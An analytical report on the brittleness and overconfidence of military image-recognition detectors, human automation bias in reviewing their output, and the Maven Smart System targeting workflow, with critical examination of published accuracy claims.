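| Disturbance | Accuracy on clean images | Medium (grade 3 of 5) | Severe (grade 5) |
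|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Nobody could classify a scene under full cloud, so low accuracy was expected, but the networks' confidence did not fall to match. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was under 0.04 on clean images and ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 under the heaviest cloud, depending on the network. The missile program's 0.65 would fit within that range.

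Networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images became more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Their internal numbers changed less when the picture got worse, perhaps because they had been trained to ignore such disturbances. Lehmann and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because their evidence is only a correlation.

### Rescaling the scores

The simplest remedy is to correct the scores afterwards without changing the network. Temperature scaling, the best-known method, divides every z by a constant, T, which engineers choose so that scores match results on labelled images. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75.

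If the missile program used the formula above, no value of T could have corrected its scores. Dividing a positive z by a positive T leaves it positive, so the score stays above 0.5. Subtracting about 3.3 from each z would bring 0.9 down to 0.25, but to find that number, the engineers would have needed labelled overhead images of missiles, which they evidently lacked. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new conditions, likewise says that rescaling assumes the labelled images resemble those the detector will meet. Even a perfect correction would leave 150 false alarms among the 200 boxes, but the analyst would know to expect them.

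Recent results are mostly discouraging for large changes. Lehmann and colleagues chose T on 400 clean images and found that it could not offset the damage from cloud or noise. In *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), calibration error rose with the severity of the disturbance for every method tested, including the paper's own, which did best. The audit of 3D reconstruction corrected most of the overconfidence across a whole dataset, but not in single scenes, which are what an analyst works on.

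Researchers disagree about how much rescaling can help detectors. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on finding people in infrared drone images, argues that the error arises in training and no later rescaling can correct it. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) cites a systematic study which found that well-designed rescaling can beat methods applied during training. Both could be right if rescaling works well in familiar conditions but fails when the sensor changes.

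The most hopeful results come from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a new location. For a single network, adding some unrelated pictures of surface textures to the images used for rescaling helped, but it often worsened calibration on familiar images. Averaging the outputs of three networks also helped.

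Lehmann and colleagues found that averaging could not offset the damage, but their five classifiers were all built on the same network and probably shared its mistakes. Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained networks. An air force that wants to use software to check a detector's results should presumably also use separately trained networks.

### Flagging unfamiliar images

Software can also try to recognize unfamiliar images and pass them to a person, but its confidence score is a poor guide to which images are unfamiliar. Lehmann and colleagues found that under the heaviest cloud, nearly every prediction still scored too high to be set aside, although only 15 percent were right.

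Other methods compare the network's internal numbers for a new image with those for its training images. Lehmann and colleagues mention one, TARDIS, whose developers tested it on 17 kinds of change in satellite imagery. These methods may work poorly on networks whose internal numbers barely change when the picture does. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial images in different weather for testing rules that catch a detector's errors. There is still little evidence of how well such methods would work for military detectors.

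A simpler check would probably have been enough for the missile test. Image files often record the camera angle, so a few lines of code could reject any image taken outside the range of angles used in training. This wouldn't detect problems caused by snow, new paint or a decoy, but it would have caught the failure Simpson described.

### New angles and synthetic images

With flagging, an analyst only learns to ignore the detector. Engineers need overhead images to make it work from overhead, and even then some of the gap may remain. *CrossVL* used a network design and training schedule built around paired views from the ground and the air. Accuracy on aerial images rose from 58.7 to 61.0, and the gap between the two views shrank from 8.6 points to 6.7. With the training schedule alone, the gap widened to 12.6 points. Xia, Zhang and their team tried a correction that needed no labels from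 the steeper views, but it recovered less than two of the 32 points their network had lost.

Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are also scarce, Defense One notes, whereas a company building driverless cars can film pedestrians from every side. The military may have plenty of missile images from one angle and almost none from another.

Synthetic images are the usual substitute. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* achieved its gains in Utah with an image generator that produced artificial aerial pictures and marked the vehicles in them. But cars are common, and the researchers had real pictures of Utah to work from. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that the synthetic images in the RarePlanes dataset differ enough from real ones to create their own domain shift. *Generalization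 Under Scrutiny* adds that methods that adapt well from synthetic to real images often fail between two real settings, where the layout, scale and mix of objects change as well as the appearance.

Synthetic images probably help most when the viewing angle changes, because software can draw a 3D model of a missile from any height. The surroundings are harder to imitate, and a detector also has to learn what isn't a missile.

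### Brittleness and the case for retraining

Defense One explained the failure with a term from Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot. In *The Surprising Brittleness of AI*, she calls an algorithm brittle if it cannot adapt "to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". By her account, a network learns from tens of thousands of pictures that certain mathematical relationships go with the label "stop sign", without learning what a stop sign is. A branch across the sign can break those relationships.

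In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) attributes this to a kind of reasoning that neural networks lack. People combine what they see with what they expect, so a driver can infer where a lane marking runs under snow. Networks work only from the pixels up, so they may fail to recognize a motorcycle lying on its side after a crash, much as they might miss a missile seen from a new angle.

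The usual remedy proposed is to train the network on more examples. Simpson's diagnosis, that the Air Force had used the wrong training data, implies the same remedy, and Maven's engineers in the field seemed to confirm it when they retrained a detector in about a day. Cummings accepts that more examples are one answer but doubts that it is practical to keep supplying them, an approach she called "finger-in-the-dyke engineering", because every new sensor and every new condition it meets requires more data.

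The reply is right about gaps that engineers already know of, but Cummings's objection concerns gaps they have yet to find, and the missile test supports her. Before engineers can retrain a model, someone has to notice the failure and collect examples. Scores of 0.9 make the failure harder to notice, examples are hard to collect because missiles are rare, and on the first day of a war there may be no time to retrain. There is also little evidence that such gaps can be fixed quickly. Maven's rise from 60 to 80 percent is the best-known case, but nobody defined what those figures measured. The Air Force has apparently not published a retest of the missile program.

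Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, draws on crash reports from self-driving cars in California in 2023. In half of the crashes, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, possibly because the car had braked for an obstacle that did not exist. Some of these were surely ordinary collisions, since about 30 percent of crashes involving human drivers are rear-end collisions. Unexpected actions by other people accounted for another third. She writes that designers had anticipated neither problem and found them only on real roads. She therefore calls for physical test ranges for military AI, though not for a ban, and warns that testing in simulation alone may never reveal such failures.

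A brittle system should work well within some limits and badly outside them, but Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, doubts that either can be taken for granted with neural networks. If Lohn is right, a unit cannot stay safe simply by keeping to the approved conditions.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, calls brittleness a design problem rather than an operator's problem. It recommends that suppliers disclose representative training data and known failure modes before they win a contract. For the missile program, a one-line disclosure such as "oblique views of single missiles only" would have been enough to warn a buyer.

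### Decoys and camouflage

The unfamiliar images in the missile test came from a change that nobody had meant as a trick, but an opponent can create such images on purpose. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes that aerial detectors are already sensitive to changes in viewpoint, scale and light, and that this matters more when someone sets out to exploit it. Unlike the weather, an opponent can look for whatever fools the detector and keep using it.

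Camouflage mainly lowers recall. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times in an article carried by Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His figure is an estimate from experience, not a test result. He considers automatic targeting useful in large offensives where the targets are in the open.

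Decoys can lower precision even when the detector isn't at fault. Suppose an army places 40 convincing decoys among 10 real launchers. A detector that flags all 50 has a precision of 20 percent, worse than the missile program's apparent 25 percent, even if it was trained on thousands of launchers seen from the same angle. A skilled analyst with only the image to go on may be fooled too. Retraining can help once someone has identified the decoys, but that may happen only after the decoys have worked.

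## Experiments on people who work with automated detection

A detector's high-confidence errors do little harm if the analyst reviewing its output catches them. How many errors the analyst catches depends on skill and attention, but also on how the unit divides the work.

### Two ways to divide a search

Suppose an area contains 100 vehicles. An analyst searching alone misses 20 percent of them, and a detector misses 30 percent.

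In one arrangement, the detector and the analyst both search every image, and a report from either counts. A vehicle goes unreported only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, so that the vehicles the detector misses are no harder than average for the analyst, both miss 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 percent, of the vehicles.

In the other arrangement, the analyst looks only at what the detector flags. The detector flags 70 of the 100 vehicles, and the analyst recognizes 80 percent of those, or 56. Together they miss 44 percent, more than either would miss alone.

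In practice, the analyst's and the detector's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a truck under trees is hard for both to see. Suppose 20 of the 100 vehicles are under trees. The analyst misses 16 of these and 4 of the 80 in the open, while the detector misses 18 and 12. Their overall miss rates are still 20 and 30 percent. But both miss about 14 of the vehicles under trees (0.8 × 0.9 × 20) and about one in the open, so 15 percent of the vehicles go undetected, compared with 6 percent if the errors were independent.

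| Arrangement | Missed, independent errors | Missed, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 20% | 20% |
| Detector alone | 30% | 30% |
| Both search everything | 6% | 15% |
| Analyst sees only flagged objects | 44% | 35% |

The bottom row improves because the analyst and the detector now lose many of the same vehicles instead of different ones.

Showing analysts only the objects that the detector flags saves most of their time, which makes it attractive even though the detector misses some objects. Analysts save no time if they search all the imagery as well, which is roughly what Maven's first users did.

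The 6 percent figure also assumes that the analyst searches the rest of the image as carefully as if there were no boxes. If the boxes draw the analyst's attention and raise the miss rate for unflagged vehicles from 20 to 50 percent, the pair misses 15 percent of all vehicles, even with no shared blind spots.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person accepts a mistake the software made, such as a "launcher" label on a bus. In an error of omission, a person misses a launcher because the software did not flag it.

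*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an early Army experiment in which students saw about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, for three quarters of a second each. About half contained a soldier in camouflage. After each photograph, a simulated "contrast detector" reported "present" or "absent", and the student made the final decision. Depending on the group, the detector was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time, and the students knew its accuracy. They made the wrong decision 13 percent of the time when the detector was right and 27 percent of the time when it was wrong.

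The students therefore corrected most of the detector's errors. But if those two rates held in every group, human review would have raised the error rate with the best detector from 10 percent to 14 percent (0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 27), while lowering it with the worst detector from 40 percent to 19 percent. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, also found that people with an aid that was right 93 percent of the time performed worse than a statistically ideal combination of person and machine.

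*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a "team member" then gave advice, and the person could switch answers. The team member was either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

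People switched answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those who knew somewhat more, and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be right, but their measure counts switches to right and wrong answers alike, so it shows reliance and not necessarily bias. The task was also very hard for the public. In five practice rounds with no time limit, people averaged 2.65 correct answers, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject advice.

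Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a person could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

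These rates may be higher for an analyst at a screen. Everyone in the two surveys had to answer before seeing the advice, which probably made them readier to defend their answer, whereas an analyst who sees the boxes from the start has no earlier answer to defend.

Trained professionals can do much worse when automated suggestions are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing ratings supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The effect on image analysts may be smaller when the picture is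 clear, because telling a bus from a launcher is then a less subtle judgement than rating a mammogram. It could be just as large when objects are blurred or half-hidden, which is when analysts most want help.

### Missing what the software did not flag

In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) paid online workers to look for McDonald's restaurants in black-and-white satellite images. Their detector correctly classified 89 percent of the small patches that contained a restaurant and 99.5 percent of those that did not. No image had more than one restaurant, but each contained so many patches that the detector still drew between 2 and 15 boxes.

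Ninety people each searched 36 images, two thirds of which contained a restaurant. Some images were plain, some had red boxes, and others had red shading that was stronger where the detector was more confident. They found 44 percent of the restaurants in plain images, 63 percent with boxes and 71 percent with shading.

A buzzer sounded after each wrong click, so people could keep trying. In another experiment, with no buzzer and only one final answer allowed, the shares fell to 18, 29 and 34 percent. Boxes and shading also led people to report restaurants more often in images that had none. But on a measure that combines hits and false alarms, people with highlighting did better than people without it or the detector alone.

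The detector gave some restaurants a score below 0.5 and drew no box around them. Kneusel and Mozer had expected people with boxes to miss more of these restaurants, but those people found about as many as people with plain images did, so the boxes caused no measurable errors of omission. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only about a quarter of the restaurants lacked a box, and people found so few without help that the boxes could not have lowered the number much.

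Earlier studies that Kneusel and Mozer review did find omission errors. In work by Zheng and colleagues, accurate marks on medical images helped certified radiologists, but less accurate marks made them miss more of the unmarked targets. Alberdi and colleagues found that marking the wrong place on a mammogram led to twice as many missed targets as marking nothing. Drew and colleagues recorded eye movements during a laboratory search task and found that marks narrowed the area people searched.

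*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Navy experiment that is probably the closest recent equivalent to imagery analysis. The participants were 36 active-duty personnel formally trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. Each set of images contained five targets of the type the software looked for and five of other types. The software circled possible targets, with some misses and false alarms, and the operator accepted or rejected each circle. Over about 24 hours awake, each participant did one session without the software, while still alert, and three with it.

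With the software's help, the operators detected targets as accurately at the end of the night as at the start. But their confidence ratings became less reliable for telling real detections from false ones, and they trusted the software less. The ratings matter because the Navy uses them to decide what to send to check or destroy an object. It isn't clear that the software kept detection steady, because nobody did a tired session without it. Smith and colleagues also had to keep the software's hit and false-alarm rates secret, so outsiders cannot judge how much checking it needed.

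### Why rare objects escape people too

Even without software, people miss an object more often when it is rare, because they become inclined to answer "no". *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51 percent of them on average. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

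A detector can reduce this problem by removing most of the empty images. But in the earlier example of 100 launchers, only one alert in twelve was real, so launchers were still rarer among the alerts than the cells were in the experiment where students missed half of them. If analysts also missed half of the 90 launchers among the alerts, they and the detector would together find only 45 of the 100. That rate is a guess, because the experiment tested undergraduates on blood cells rather than analysts on launchers, but a unit should not assume that analysts will recognize every launcher the detector flags.

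### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust software too little, which researchers call disuse. In further experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students decided whether each photograph contained a soldier before seeing the detector's decision. At the end, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for their own correct decisions or the detector's in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students who had just learned that the detector did far better than they did, 81 percent chose their own. Nearly a quarter of the participants in one experiment explained that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

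Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that people over-rely on a machine when they see its answer first and under-rely on it when they see it afterwards. The evidence is weak because one set of experiments measured errors on each photograph and the other measured a single choice about payment.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time. For the public, this is a share of 1,592 rounds. With 702 people and five easy rounds each, four ninths of them with AI advice, the expected total is about 1,560, so the 1,592 rounds seem to include those in which the advice matched the person's first answer. Someone who was right, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice, so the figure does not show how often people refused a correction they needed.

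Obvious mistakes especially damage trust. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that people rated a detector lower when it missed someone who was easy to see. They praised it for finding people who were only tiny dots in the distance, but the experiment included no false alarms, which might have made them suspicious of such detections. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Madhavan and colleagues in which mistakes on easy targets reduced trust even though the software was perfect on hard ones. An analyst who judges a detector by its most obvious errors may therefore ignore it on hard targets, where it is most useful.

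False alarms also make people slower to respond to alerts, or more likely to ignore them, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. The operators in Somalia who disconnected Maven were an extreme case, though they may have been right to do so because the software was wrong so often.

### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to show the detector's confidence. Shading did better than boxes in the restaurant search, and in tests with handwritten digits it helped people even when the simulated detector was weak. But people follow the shading. They found restaurants faster where the detector's score was higher, and in one of the digit tests, random shading seemed to make them find fewer targets than no shading. With a detector as badly calibrated as the Air Force's missile program, strong shading would lead analysts to the false alarms.

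Another option is to make analysts search an image before they see the boxes. Kneusel and Mozer cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which marks shown from the start made radiologists' detection worse, while marks shown after a first reading had little effect. The delay seems to prevent harm, but it also removes most of the benefit and all of the time savings.

Training probably helps, but the evidence for it is indirect. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they differed from the public in more than their education. They took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar. Neither knowledge of AI nor skill in the practice rounds predicted who would accept wrong advice, so it is unclear what made the cadets more careful. They also switched answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested,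 compared with 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues count this as good judgement, but the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were trusting a label unrelated to its accuracy. Experience helped the radiologists too, but even the most experienced got most of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

There is better evidence for planted test items. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. One third of the images were test items with known answers, and users learned immediately whether they had labelled them correctly. Among the other images, 20 percent of the cells were cancerous. When the test items had the same share, people missed roughly 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells in the other images.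 When half of the test items were cancerous, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

A military unit could plant images of known launchers in the same way, which would also let it estimate recall during a war. If analysts find 35 of 50 planted launchers, they probably find about 70 percent of similar real ones. The test would have to include launchers that the detector misses, to reveal errors of omission, and some false boxes, to reveal errors of commission.

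A second reader is useful only if the readers make different mistakes and the unit combines their answers sensibly. If each person finds a target with probability p, the chance that a majority of three finds it is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote among three readers detects more targets than a single reader only when p, the chance that one reader detects a target, is above one half. The students who missed 51 percent of rare cells had a p of 0.49, for which the formula gives 0.48, so a vote would detect slightly fewer. Epping and colleagues found that misses in the students' answers also rose as the number of voters grew from one to seven. If a report from any one of three readers counted instead, they would miss only 13 percent, provided that their errors were independent, but they would raise more false alarms.

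Asking people for probabilities works better than counting their votes. On DiagnosUs, when the test images had the same 20 percent share of cancerous cells as the rest, a majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28 percent of the cancerous cells. Averaging nine people's probabilities, and correcting them using the test images, reduced the misses to about 9 percent, with false alarms on about 3 percent of healthy cells. The method is promising, but few units can spare nine analysts for one image.

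Rules about time have the least supporting evidence. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people switched answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and more heavily hidden aircraft. The DiagnosUs users had no time limit and still missed more than a third of the rare cells, so more time alone does not prevent such misses.

A minimum time per item might help mainly by limiting how much the software can send. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) describes DASH 2, an experiment in which software matched weapons to already identified targets. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Someone reading 6,000 solutions in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. In one case only 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, though a single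 change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Henley says the software's accuracy was on par with people's but doesn't report how many invalid recommendations the crews caught.

### Students and online workers as stand-ins for analysts

Most of this evidence comes from people who do not analyze imagery for a living. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues used nearly 275 students from one Oklahoma university in three related experiments. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was an adequate substitute in their task because there was no reason to expect military personnel to do it differently. In their later work with Samotin, however, cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as the public and got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public.

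Cadets also differ from analysts. They spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of their course points, and had no reason to fear the consequences of a mistake. Online workers in some experiments may be more attentive than an analyst in the tenth hour of a shift. Kneusel and Mozer, for example, excluded anyone who switched to another browser window during the task.

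Analysts probably err in the same direction, since experts in other fields do. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a study in which researchers secretly shuffled a computer's ranking of possible fingerprint matches. Examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared to be the computer's best match. The size of the errors is much less certain, because it depends on how hard the images are, how often the software is wrong and how much the reviewer already knows.

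The benefits of highlighting may carry over to trained analysts less well than the errors do. Laboratory studies found that detection software helped radiologists, but a large study of practising radiologists, which Kneusel and Mozer cite, found that it did not improve the accuracy of mammography on any measure. A trained analyst who already finds most launchers can gain less from boxes than a novice who finds 44 percent of restaurants, and neglecting the rest of the image would cause the analyst to miss more objects they would otherwise have found.

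## Maven Smart System and the 18th Airborne Corps

In most of these experiments, people judged one picture at a time, and their mistakes harmed no one. With Maven Smart System, the same kind of judgement starts a process that can end in a strike. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, that deploys at short notice, did more than any other unit to turn the software into a targeting tool. Most of the public evidence on the software's speed and accuracy comes from the corps.

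The name "Maven" now refers to two things. NGA Maven is a set of computer-vision models that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs to detect objects in imagery. Maven Smart System is the Palantir platform that shows those detections alongside other data. According to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025), that data can include social media posts and readiness reports from friendly units. Central Command's version had 179 data sources in 2024, according to a count by Manson that CSIS cites.

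### From a yellow box to a strike order

Users first choose which algorithms to run on the data, as Probasco describes. The detector then draws a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label. The software also calculates the object's location, but NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists automating the accuracy of locations among the agency's aims, so analysts presumably still refine some points by hand.

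Staff then judge whether attacking the object is worthwhile and lawful. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a Bloomberg report from February 2024, describes a map with yellow outlines around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and places the military must not strike, such as schools and hospitals. The blue outlines help only if someone keeps the list of these places current, since a clinic that opened last month may have no outline.

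For a target that passes, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or weapons. An operator picks one, the software sends the request up the chain of command, and a commander approves or refuses it. After approval, the operator can order the strike and watch its effects on screen. Analysts examine the damage afterwards and can store their assessment in the same system.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
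|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Brings the data feeds together | Chooses the algorithms |
| Detection | Draws a yellow box and names the class | Nothing |
| Validation | Shows the image and the label | Accepts or rejects the label |
| Location | Calculates coordinates | Probably refines some of them |
| Filtering | Outlines no-strike places in blue | Judges whether the target is lawful and worth attacking |
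| Choice of weapon | Ranks the available aircraft and weapons | Picks one |
| Approval | Carries the request up the chain of command | Approves or refuses |
| Strike | Passes on the order | Gives the order and fires |
| Damage assessment | Gathers new images and stores the result | Judges the damage |

A person acts at every step except detection, but only the analyst at the validation step is there mainly to check the label. Everyone after that works on other questions, such as legality or the choice of weapon, and will probably accept the label. If the analyst accepts a bus mislabeled as a launcher, the commander sees a validated launcher with coordinates and a weapon already chosen. Somebody may still notice the mistake, but the later steps don't require anyone to look for it.

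Before the platform existed, the same work ran through eight or nine separate systems, and people moved detections between them by hand, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Probasco describes the manual process as inefficient and prone to error. Ending it is a clear gain, because one mistyped digit in a coordinate can send a shell to the wrong village. It also has a drawback, because each handover, though slow, meant that another person saw the target.

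Large language models have since added a further stage of analysis after detection. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts develop possible courses of action. A written summary of thousands of detections is much harder for an analyst to check than a single yellow box, which can be compared with the picture fairly easily.

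### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020 and developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Col. Joseph O'Callaghan led the corps's AI targeting work. Soldiers practised the whole targeting sequence, first in basic simulations and eventually with units firing live rounds at practice targets. OODA Loop (2024) quotes Bloomberg's account of an early success in which soldiers hit a tank, presumably a practice target, that an AI program had located and identified. No American soldiers had done this before.

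Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so soldiers soon found out whether a new version worked well. At least 21 companies took part, and perhaps as many as 70, with several sometimes competing at the same task, including computer vision. Gen. Erik Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged the work by how efficient targeting became rather than by whether developers met a schedule. That kept developers focused on something soldiers needed, but it also rewarded speed, which is good only if someone also counts the errors.

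Many soldiers were sceptical at first, and one said the software didn't work. Later they became more selective. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, they noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. This is some of the best evidence for human review in Maven's history, because the soldiers caught the kind of domain shift that may not be apparent from a detector's confidence scores. However, they had unusual help from company engineers, who sat beside them during the exercises.

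### What "matched" rests on

The most repeated claim about the system comes from Probasco's study, published in August 2024 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco writes that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 people and is widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history.

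The study gives no footnote for this claim and does not define "performance", which could mean targets per day, the time from detection to firing, the share of targets hit or some combination of these. The researchers interviewed members of the corps, watched an exercise in June 2023 and received data from the system, which the corps supplied under a formal agreement. But the study leaves out details of the system because it is still in use. The claim of matched performance therefore rests on the corps's unpublished data, its officers' word or both.

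The comparison is also uneven because the 2003 cell worked in a war, while the 20 soldiers worked in exercises. The count of 20 also leaves out the people who labelled the training images, the engineers who built the detectors and the company staff who helped on site. Probasco writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, which may include similar support staff. If so, the saving in staff is much smaller than a hundredfold.

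Repetition has made the claim sound firmer. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* restated matching performance as managing "the same workload". Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, went further in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), saying that the corps had used the two Maven systems to "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* (2026) repeated the comparison, citing only its own 2024 study. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of the system's productivity, which is true mostly because there are so few other public measures.

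The software surely saves a lot of labour, since it now does much of the copying, sorting and plotting that people used to do. The hundredfold figure has some data behind it, but it is better read as a slogan than as a measurement.

### The 84 and 60 percent figures

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from Manson, who told Hendrix that she visited the corps in about 2023 and saw an unclassified demonstration. Her February 2024 Bloomberg report said that the corps's soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. Maven's rate could fall to 30 percent on a snowy day.

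*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* attributes the weakness outside deserts to training data that was largely desert scenes. These figures come with a human baseline, which the 2017 figures of 60 and 80 percent lacked, but "correctly identify" could again refer to recall or precision.

If both are recall, and people and software make independent errors, the division of work matters a great deal:

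- Soldiers and software both search everything: they miss 0.16 × 0.40, or about 6 percent of the tanks.
- Soldiers check only what the software flags: they find 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50 percent.
- The same in snow: they find 0.30 × 0.84, or about 25 percent.

The last figure is generous, because soldiers surely do worse in snow too. A small cell that relied on the yellow boxes would have worked much faster than soldiers searching alone but found far fewer tanks in each image. It might still have found more in total, because it could cover much more ground. If the 60 percent figure measured precision instead, four in ten boxes were wrong, and the soldiers' main task was to reject them.

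These figures are nearly three years old, and nobody seems to have published newer ones. Tech Brew still used them in 2026 to discuss Maven's accuracy in the war with Iran. It described them as rates for objects in general, such as telling a truck from a tree, although the Bloomberg figures were for tanks. NGA says that Maven has helped military commands by improving the accuracy of its models "to meet or exceed" human performance, but it gives no numbers, and it is unclear from the wording whether the models have reached that level. After several more years of labelling and training, the current models are very probably better than 60 percent. Only people with access to the secret tests can know how much better they are and whether they still fail in snow.

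### "Points of interest" in Ukraine

Part of the corps deployed to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By May, after some technical trouble, the corps was regularly sending the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest", according to Kraus. Each was a small package of data on a potential target, often with an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. On some days the corps sent 70 with Maven's help, and on its busiest day it sent 267.

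The name was a deliberate euphemism. American officials avoided "target" because it would have implied that the United States was fighting Russia directly. In the terms of the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, the corps could say that it selected no targets. Americans and their software detected, identified and roughly located the objects, and Ukrainians decided which to attack. But this division between the two armies' roles was probably less clear in practice than on paper. Kraus calls the points targets, and an elevation and a time stamp are most useful to someone who intends to fire. The points also became easier to strike once the United States had supplied rocket launchers with GPS-guided missiles.

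The detectors needed a lot of work to be useful in Ukraine. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the team began with more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22 and kept only about two dozen. Training one could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. The algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The problem with tanks matters more in a long war, because wrecks accumulate and can draw missiles that would be wasted on them.

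The counts of 70 and 267 points don't measure how many points were correct or how many the Ukrainians attacked. The pace did leave time for checking. If 20 people worked an eight-hour shift on the record day, they would have had 160 hours for 267 points, or about 36 minutes of one person's time per point.

### One thousand decisions an hour

Army leaders have a much faster pace in mind. Probasco reports that they want firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, choosing and dismissing targets. The time available for each is easy to work out:

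- For the whole cell: 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 3.6 seconds
- If 20 people share the decisions equally: 3.6 × 20 = 72 seconds of one person's time

Seventy-two seconds is long enough to examine a clear picture of a tank but far too short to find out who lives in a house. The figure also assumes that all 20 people spend all their time reviewing targets. If only five of them do, each decision gets 18 seconds. A commander's approval can't be divided among staff this way. Army Times describes the goal as helping "a commander" to process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, and one commander who personally considered each of them would have 3.6 seconds per decision.

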